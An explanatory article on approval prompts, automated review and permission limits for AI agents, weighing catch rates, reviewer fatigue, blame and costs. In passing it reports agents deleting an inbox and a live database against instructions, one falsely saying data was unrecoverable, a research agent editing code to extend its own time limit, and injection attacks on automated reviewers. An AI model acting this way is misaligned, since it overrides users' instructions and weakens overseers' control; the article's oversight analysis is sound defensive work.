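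This is the accident that most resembles the Harlow fraud. The reviewer could open everything in the payment and find what she expected, because the false information came from outside the payment system. She needs to call Harlow for the same reason the officer needed to call Pacific Command.

### When an agent doesn't ask

Some of the best-known accidents with AI agents happened without an approval prompt. In early 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". Yan recounts that the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. According to Yue, the inbox was so large that the agent's software condensed the earlier conversation to save space and lost her instruction.

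In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted his live database. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to make any without permission. The agent said the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss.

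Neither Yue nor Lemkin approved an action without reading it. Each had asked an agent to check with them before acting, but nothing outside the agent enforced the request. An inspection step can't help here because there is no approve button to lock. The first fix is a program that intercepts the deletion regardless of what the agent remembers or decides. Then the prompt "Delete 200 messages from your real inbox?" would probably have been enough for Yue, who was alert and trying to stop the agent.

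A limit can't work as a gate if the agent can change it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a test of The AI Scientist, a research agent that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran over the time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. An agent that can edit its own permission settings could remove an inspection step in the same way.

Other harmful actions do pass through a working approval gate. In Yan's simulation, the agent in the group that wrote standing rules carried out 148 actions beyond its task, and people had approved all but 15 of them. A better approval prompt might have made a difference for the actions people approved.

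Before redesigning its approval prompt, a company investigating an accident involving its AI agent should check whether the prompt appeared. If the agent bypassed it, adding a retyping step would slow every legitimate request without preventing another bypass.

### The accidents that didn't happen

Accident reports are a poor guide to how often a confirmation step works. Suppose traders at one bank mistype 100 large orders and a prompt stops 99 of them. At another bank, the prompt is useless and the only mistyped order goes through. Both banks have one accident, and both investigators would write about a trader who clicked "OK". The 99 cancelled orders might not appear in any public document.

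This biases the evidence against confirmation prompts of every kind, including inspection steps. It also hides successes of the controls that the regulators preferred. New York's hard limit may have stopped several huge orders since 2013, or none.

Public stories about agents may also overrepresent missing gates, because "It deleted my data after I told it to ask" makes a better post than "I approved the deletion without reading it" and is less embarrassing to tell. These cases therefore can't show which failure is more common.

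Investigators also know the outcome before they begin. A $196 billion total looks impossible to miss once someone has pointed it out. The reports are more useful for finding ways a step can fail than for judging how careless the person was.

### A record of consent

An inspection step could leave the reviewer worse off after an accident. A reviewer who approved the Harlow fraud from a plain prompt could truthfully say that the screen never showed her the bank account. If she had been required to inspect the payment first, the log would show that she opened the bank details before approving it, and her employer could use that entry as proof that she knew what she was approving.

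Madeleine Clare Elish, who researches the social effects of technology, called this kind of position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having limited control over what happened, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it.

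Passi and Singh apply the idea to AI agents. They quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, which assured users that "you're always in control" because the agent requests permission before consequential actions. In their view, this approach treats the user as the safety mechanism without ensuring that she can do the job. She can't use a pause button effectively if she can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

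Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that applications tell people to review, audit and double-check an agent's work but provide almost none of the mechanisms they need to do so. They add that users have to do their own jobs while judging whether each action is correct and safe, and whether it is likely to have side effects. Passi is an author of both papers, so they shouldn't count as two independent assessments.

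The objection applies even if inspection works fairly well. Suppose it cut unsafe approvals from 55% to 43%, as displaying the exact arguments did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Out of 100 harmful requests, reviewers would stop 12 more but still approve 43, each with a record that somebody had inspected it. The company would lose less money, but its reviewers might take more of the blame for the remaining losses.

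It is unclear how often employers shift blame this way. Passi and Singh base their report on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers test agents on ordinary scientific tasks. Their fieldwork shows how hard it can be to reconstruct what an agent did, but it doesn't examine who gets disciplined after a failure.

Blame in the older accidents fell on both individuals and organizations. In Hawaii, the state dismissed the employee who sent the alert, and the head of the agency resigned, as Big Island Video News (2018) reported. The state's investigation had also blamed "insufficient management controls" and poor software design, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*. In the Citigroup case, regulators acknowledged the trader's mistake but fined the firm a total of 61.6 million pounds for inadequate controls.

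### When a traceable decision is fair

The reply to the blame objection is that an organisation can't correct its mistakes, or hold anyone responsible for them, without knowing who decided what. Removing the record wouldn't reliably protect the reviewer either, because her manager could still say she should have checked, and she would have less evidence of what she had been shown.

The Citigroup case supports this reply. Investigators could establish that the pop-up showed 18 of 711 warnings, that the trader could override them without reading them, and that a missing price had produced a reassuring number. With those details, it was possible to criticise the system's design as well as the trader's action. In Hawaii, investigators had only a written statement from the officer and at first couldn't tell whether the officer had made a slip or acted on a mistaken belief.

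Records from before the accident can also help explain it. The PRA considered Citigroup's failings worse because supervisors and the firm's own auditors had repeatedly reported weaknesses in its trading controls. If a finance reviewer has complained three times that the account number is hard to find, the company should keep those complaints with her approvals, along with how many requests were waiting for her at the time of each approval. A log of only her name, the time and "approved" makes it easy to blame her but provides little information about what went wrong.

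Even with a complete record, it is fair to hold the reviewer responsible only if she could have made a different decision. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only when reviewers have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene meaningfully, all of which can be checked.

If a reviewer has an hour for 400 requests, she has nine seconds for each. Hossain and colleagues' participants typically took 23.4 seconds. At that pace she would need about two hours and 36 minutes, so a company that gives her one hour has decided that she won't read most of the requests.

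A reviewer needs more than a general course on AI to be competent. Citibank's staff used the loan software regularly and still misunderstood the settings that mattered. Before making someone responsible for approving database commands, a company could test whether she can tell ten harmful commands from ten harmless ones. If she can't, the company needs a clearer display or a different reviewer.

A reviewer's authority to refuse depends on what happens after a denial. Suppose she blocks the Harlow payment, a manager approves it ten seconds later without calling Harlow, and the reviewer's next appraisal mentions that she delays suppliers. She has little real authority, even though she can click Deny. A company can look at its past denials to see who overruled them, why, and whether the reviewer suffered for it.

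Mitchell and colleagues would also protect reviewers' attention by rotating them and training them to recognize signs of fatigue. They add that developers may use people's responses to train later models. An approval that a reviewer gave without reading could then teach an agent that the action was acceptable.

None of these authors wants to remove friction. Passi and Singh call for deliberate points at which people can inspect, contest, redirect or stop an agent's work, but they want the companies that build and deploy agents to share responsibility for making those points useful. Their objection applies most strongly to a company that adds the inspection step and changes nothing else about the reviewer's job.

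### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions compulsory for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or banks use to judge whether someone can repay a loan. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

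The system must also enable the people overseeing it to remain aware of automation bias. In the experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, a written request to check the publisher had little effect on people installing software, so awareness is a modest requirement. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure the catch rate, or to lock an approve button until the reviewer has opened the action.

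It does require a second opinion in one case, when a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as their face. With some exceptions, the organisation using the system can't act on the result until two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks matter when designing any second approval, because Citibank's three approvers shared the same misunderstanding.

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It doesn't explicitly mention time, but it would be hard to argue that a reviewer with nine seconds for each decision has that support. Mitchell and colleagues criticise governance frameworks in general because they contain little about whether overseers can realistically do what the rules expect at every decision.

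None of these duties applies yet. The main high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them, as The National Law Review explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices would normally fall outside both groups, so the clerk who approves the Harlow payment will depend on her employer for the time and authority to refuse it.

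## When is the extra step worth its cost?

A finance reviewer may inspect hundreds of payments before she stops one fraud, so the company pays for the step long before it gets anything back. For a single request, the step is worth having when

b × c × L > t × w + (1 − b) × f × D + h

The left side is the loss the step is expected to prevent, and the right side is the time and attention it takes and the wrong denials it causes.

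| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Share of requests that are harmful | 1 in 500 |
| c | Gain in catch rate | 11.7 points |
| L | Loss from each harmful action that goes through | to be found |
| t | Time the step adds | 7.1 seconds |
| w | Price of the reviewer's time | $60 an hour |
| f | Rise in the share of legitimate requests denied | 1.7 points |
| D | Cost of each wrong denial | $20 |
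| h | Cost of attention lost at later prompts | 0 |

The values for c, t and f are the differences between the short description and the exact arguments in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. The other values are invented.

Over 500 requests, the step takes 59 minutes, or 59 dollars of the reviewer's time. It also causes eight or nine extra wrong denials, at a cost of about 170 dollars. In return, the company gets an 11.7% better chance of stopping the one harmful request, so

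break-even loss = 229 ÷ 0.117 ≈ 1,950 dollars

The Harlow payment, at 48,200 dollars, is about 25 times that figure.

Wrong denials make up three-quarters of the cost, so whether the extra step is worthwhile depends heavily on what happens after a wrong denial. If the agent finds another acceptable way to do the job, D is close to zero and the break-even loss falls to about 500 dollars. If each wrong denial costs 200 dollars, the break-even loss rises to 15,000 dollars. In the hospital trial where a block delayed treatment by up to three days, a wrong denial could do as much harm as a wrong approval.

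The other values matter too:

| Change to the example | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| None | $1,950 |
| c is 1 point | $22,900 |
| c is zero | None: the step never pays |
| h is 1 dollar | $6,200 |
| b is 1 in 50,000 | $196,000 |
| b is 1 in 20 | $75 |

Even a very large potential loss doesn't justify the extra step if the step does nothing to prevent it. The cautious interval for c ran from about −6 to 29 points, so the true gain could be zero. The gain will certainly be close to zero for violations that the arguments don't reveal, as with the auditor's file.

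A large loss L can't outweigh a large h either. Suppose each inspection tires the reviewer slightly and lowers her catch rate by 0.117 points at each of the next 100 prompts. If those prompts carry the same risks, the step loses as many catches later as it gains now. Raising L doesn't help, because each later miss then does more harm too. Participants in the experiment made only 12 decisions each, which left little time for such an effect to show, so setting h to zero is an assumption that favours the step.

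The easiest value to improve is b, because the company chooses which requests get the step. If one in 20 payments to a recently changed account were fraudulent, inspecting those payments would break even if each fraudulent payment lost the company 75 dollars. At one in 50,000, which might be closer to the rate for accounts the company has used for years, the loss would have to be 196,000 dollars.

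The formula works with averages, so it undervalues the step for a small firm that one large fraud would bankrupt. It also undervalues the step if the company leaves other people's losses out of L. For example, an agent that deletes customers' photographs may do little harm to its owner but a great deal to the customers.

### People who switch the prompts off

An extra step can't catch anything for users who have turned it off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed.

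Some of these choices are sensible, since nobody needs to approve a command that lists files. But many of the rules are much broader than they look. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% have one allowing every command run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. The article doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Someone who allows Python so that the agent can run tests has also allowed it to delete or upload files, because a Python program can do both.

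The 62% includes people who bypassed the prompts only once, so it overstates how many habitually work without them. But an inspection step would give people more reason to bypass the prompts.

How much avoidance would cancel the benefit? In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers caught 45% of harmful requests from the description and 56.7% from the exact arguments. If the step led more than about one in five reviewers to switch off prompts completely, the overall catch rate would be lower than with the plain prompt:

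0.79 × 56.7% ≈ 45%

Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval by the user was one of the causes in 80 of their 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In one, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had a reasonable purpose, but the protection stayed off after the job was done. A safer control would have allowed deletions only in one folder and only for an hour.

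An employer can prevent much of this by managing the settings centrally, though it can't stop people from opening a panel and ignoring what it shows. Individual developers usually control their own settings, so a step designed for them has to be tolerable enough that they leave it on.

### Do fewer prompts get better attention?

A common answer to approval fatigue is to ask less often, on the theory that people will look harder at the remaining prompts. Yan's August 2026 study of a simulated day of errands offers a small test of this theory. It divided 113 participants into three groups. People in the first approved every action, and people in the second wrote their own standing rules. In the third, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the person. All participants saw the same action descriptions.

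| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts for actions outside the task | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Those actions approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average total time | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who saw fewer prompts didn't deny more of the bad requests. The automated-review group is the cleaner comparison, because the model sent all seven actions outside the task to every participant. Seven of their ten prompts should have been denied, which should have made people more suspicious. They still approved slightly more of the bad requests than the people who saw 18 prompts, though the difference could be chance.

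The rule-writing group did much worse, which is harder to explain. Their rules may have already blocked the actions they felt most strongly about, so that only the more acceptable ones reached a prompt, but this can't account for most of the gap. Even counting the 31 actions their rules blocked and the 15 their rules allowed, 148 of 245 (60%) went through.

Later recruitment doesn't explain this difference either. Yan repeated the analysis with only the people recruited during the original random assignment. The rule-writing group blocked 25 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than the group that approved everything, although that sample included only 16 rule-writers.

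Perhaps the rules changed how people interpreted the approval prompts. People could set each type of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Someone who has said "ask me before spending money" may take the prompt as a sign that the system is working. She may then consider whether spending 25 dollars is acceptable, when she should consider whether she wanted a lounge pass at all. Yan's design can't test this, because the groups differed in several ways at once.

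In 56 cases, a participant had said before the task that the assistant should never take a particular action, but then chose an "ask" rule that covered it. Participants approved 24 of those actions when the prompt appeared. Participants in all three groups still reported feeling highly in control.

A firm rule would sometimes have worked better than any prompt. No assigned task needed private messages or bank records, so "never" would have stopped every attempt to read them without blocking any assigned work. Only 10 of 35 people chose it, but they couldn't know what the day would involve, and "never" rules elsewhere blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

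The study shows that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough by itself, but it doesn't show what happens when someone goes from 300 prompts a day to ten. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anybody, so cutting them to ten may not have relieved any fatigue. Writing rules also didn't reliably save time in this short session, because setting them up took much of the time they saved.

### Letting a model do the routine reviewing

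An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, and it caught far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's 1,053 testers did. Anthropic also compared automated review with manual approval in real use, by examining coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 2.4% of those under automated review and 6.3% of those under manual approval involved unrequested harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database.

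These rates cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged, so they don't show how often each method leads to harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people run the same number of sessions under each method, and that 63 sessions under each are seriously harmful. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates come out at 6.3% and 2.4% even though harm is equally common. Anthropic says automated review lets the agent work for longer, which could give the safety systems more harmless activity to flag. The bias could also favor manual review.

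Users also chose whether to keep manual approval, and those who kept it may have had different tasks or less experience. Anthropic limited the sample to accounts that share their data, and the article gives percentages without the number of sessions behind them. The result is consistent with automated review being safer, but a company couldn't use it to estimate its own risk.

An outside test found a serious weakness in judging commands by their text. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of `make clean`, which normally removes files a program can regenerate. A file in the project determines what gets deleted, so the same command can remove temporary files in one project and all the source code in another.

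A reviewer called Caper first runs the agent's command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. A model then receives a short report of what the command did and decides whether to keep the result. If it blocks the command, the system restores the earlier state and gives the agent a reason.

| Inside Claude Code | Harm in 682 development tasks | Harm in 102 tasks with a destructive tool | Harmless versions of those 102 blocked |
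|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's own reviewer | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

In the third and fourth columns, each destructive tool has a harmless version with the same name, run by the same command for the same request. When Caper's model decided without the report of effects, it tended to block both, including 61.8% of the harmless versions. In its standalone form, with the report, it blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions.

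The test used another company's model in place of Anthropic's for both reviewers, and a third company's model as the agent, so it is better evidence about what a reviewer needs to see than about how Anthropic's product performs. It is also relevant to inspection by people. A person who carefully reads `make clean` has no more information than the model that couldn't distinguish the two projects, so c would be close to zero for that command.

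Automated review takes little time or money by the standards of the cost test. The standalone version of Caper typically took 3.2 seconds to decide, plus about half a second to run an allowed command in isolation. Model fees were about two cents for a whole task, while a single inspection in the example took 12 cents of the reviewer's time. A wrong block may also cause less delay, because the agent can often find another way without waiting for anyone. Anthropic's system returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

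Wang and colleagues argue that people are still necessary because an automated reviewer can't know what the user left unsaid. For example, a user who asks an agent to "fix this bug" may have an unstated reason why it mustn't touch a certain file. They also warn that an attacker who can mislead the agent with planted text may be able to mislead the model checking it.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks of that kind. With automated review on, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without review, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, separately aimed synthetic attacks at the reviewer itself. The reviewer initially missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

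Another of Wang and colleagues' arguments quickly became dated. They pointed out that none of the 21 production systems they examined in April 2026 relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. But in August Anthropic made automated review the default in its coding agent, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. These changes show only that a large developer now considers automated review good enough for ordinary work. The point about unstated wishes still holds, and Wang and colleagues favour having models filter requests and people judge the ones that need it.

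### Limits, plans and undo

A company can also restrict what the agent can do, so that fewer harmful requests reach a reviewer. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud division, argues in a post covered by Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. The accounts clerk may be able to pay anybody, but her agent only needs to pay suppliers at accounts the company has already confirmed. With that limit, the agent's bank credentials wouldn't work for the account ending 7730, whether or not anyone read the prompt.

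The usual limit on a coding agent is a sandbox, which confines its commands to certain files and network addresses. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which the sandbox didn't fit the work. In some, the sandbox blocked legitimate activity such as building a project or running its tests, and the software then offered to run the command outside the sandbox. Repeated offers led people to turn the sandbox off. Sandboxes also didn't protect the files inside them, since an agent that needs to edit a project can usually delete it too.

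Approving a whole plan interrupts the reviewer once instead of many times, and it is a good time to catch an agent that has misunderstood the job. But it can't replace inspecting the payment itself. On the day of the Harlow fraud, "pay all invoices due this week" would still be a good plan, and the changed account would appear only in the payment.

Being able to undo an action reduces L. If a deleted folder can be restored in a minute, few inspection steps would be worth adding. Many of the harms reported to date were harder to undo. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether people had recovered, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. Public reports probably overrepresent permanent losses, since people are less likely to report a loss they can quickly reverse.

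It also matters who reverses the damage. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes, on their 102 destructive tasks. It showed the agent what each command had changed and left the agent to reverse any damage. The agent reversed something in 66 runs. Of the 36 runs where it reversed nothing, 33 ended in harm. Overall, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm, about five times the rate when Caper evaluated each command before keeping its effects. YoloFS is designed to include a final review by a person, which the test left out, so the results don't measure its full protection. They do suggest that an agent shouldn't be the only one checking for its own mistakes.

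Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. This takes less attention than a prompt because the action goes ahead if the user does nothing. It would be a poor choice for the Harlow payment, which the company can't count on reversing and nobody there has reason to cancel.

A longer delay could work if the company used it to get new information. Otherwise, it would only postpone the fraud. The company could hold the first payment to any changed account for a day and automatically notify the supplier at its old email address and phone number. Harlow could then say that it hadn't switched banks. If the change was genuine, a day's delay would do little harm.

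### Which actions still need a person?

Anthropic and Amazon argue against asking people to approve everything, but they still want a person to decide when the stakes are high. Anthropic says automated review reduces risk for most users but doesn't eliminate it, so it advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

That advice is a little hard to reconcile with the poor catch rate of Anthropic's own testers. It makes more sense if someone who runs a production system knows things about it that neither the testers nor the automated reviewer could know. Even so, her review should be in addition to the automated check. In Claude Code, automated review sets aside a user's very broad allow-rules, but they apply again as soon as she switches to another mode. A developer who switches out of automated review so that she can approve a production change herself may find that her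 old allow-rule for Python lets the command run without asking her.

Amazon Web Services argues in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* that if people have to approve every action, the number of decisions can overwhelm them and approval becomes a reflex, "shifting liability to humans who have been placed in a position to fail". It also says that a person should make the final decision when an agent could change valuable production data, start a financial transaction or send sensitive information outside the company.

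Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, is more doubtful about human reviewers. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he expects them to start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to a nurse who answers every alarm on her first day but misses a real emergency after weeks of false ones. He gives no figures for agent approvals. He wants whoever deploys an agent to remain responsible for what it does, even if nobody approved the action. In Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge*, AWS engineer Marc Brooker describes a similar arrangement as putting people "on the loop", with managers setting limits for the agents.

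AWS's practical guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, sets different levels of oversight for different actions. An agent can read data without asking, one reviewer approves low-risk changes, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders get stricter treatment. Companies should limit standing permissions to a specific command or resource and not issue blanket ones. If nobody answers within a set time, the system should try another reviewer or fall back to a safe option, usually blocking the action.

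The guidance also says that fixed rules should ultimately determine which requests go to a person. A model that reads the same emails as the agent could be tricked into treating a dangerous request as routine. According to Wu and colleagues, Claude Code's automated reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not what the tools return, which partly avoids this problem. For supplier payments, it is easy to write a fixed rule, such as sending every payment over 1,000 dollars to a person if the account has changed in the past 30 days. Emails can't influence this rule, provided the agent can't edit the date of the change.

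AWS would then relax the rule for a type of action once the records show that the agent's recommendations, the reviewers' decisions and the results have agreed for long enough. The results should count for more than the decisions, because reviewers who approve 97% of requests will agree with the agent nearly all the time even if they read nothing. A company that took this agreement as proof that the agent is reliable could be removing the review because reviewers had approved requests without reading them. Harlow's confirmation that last month's money arrived would be better evidence.
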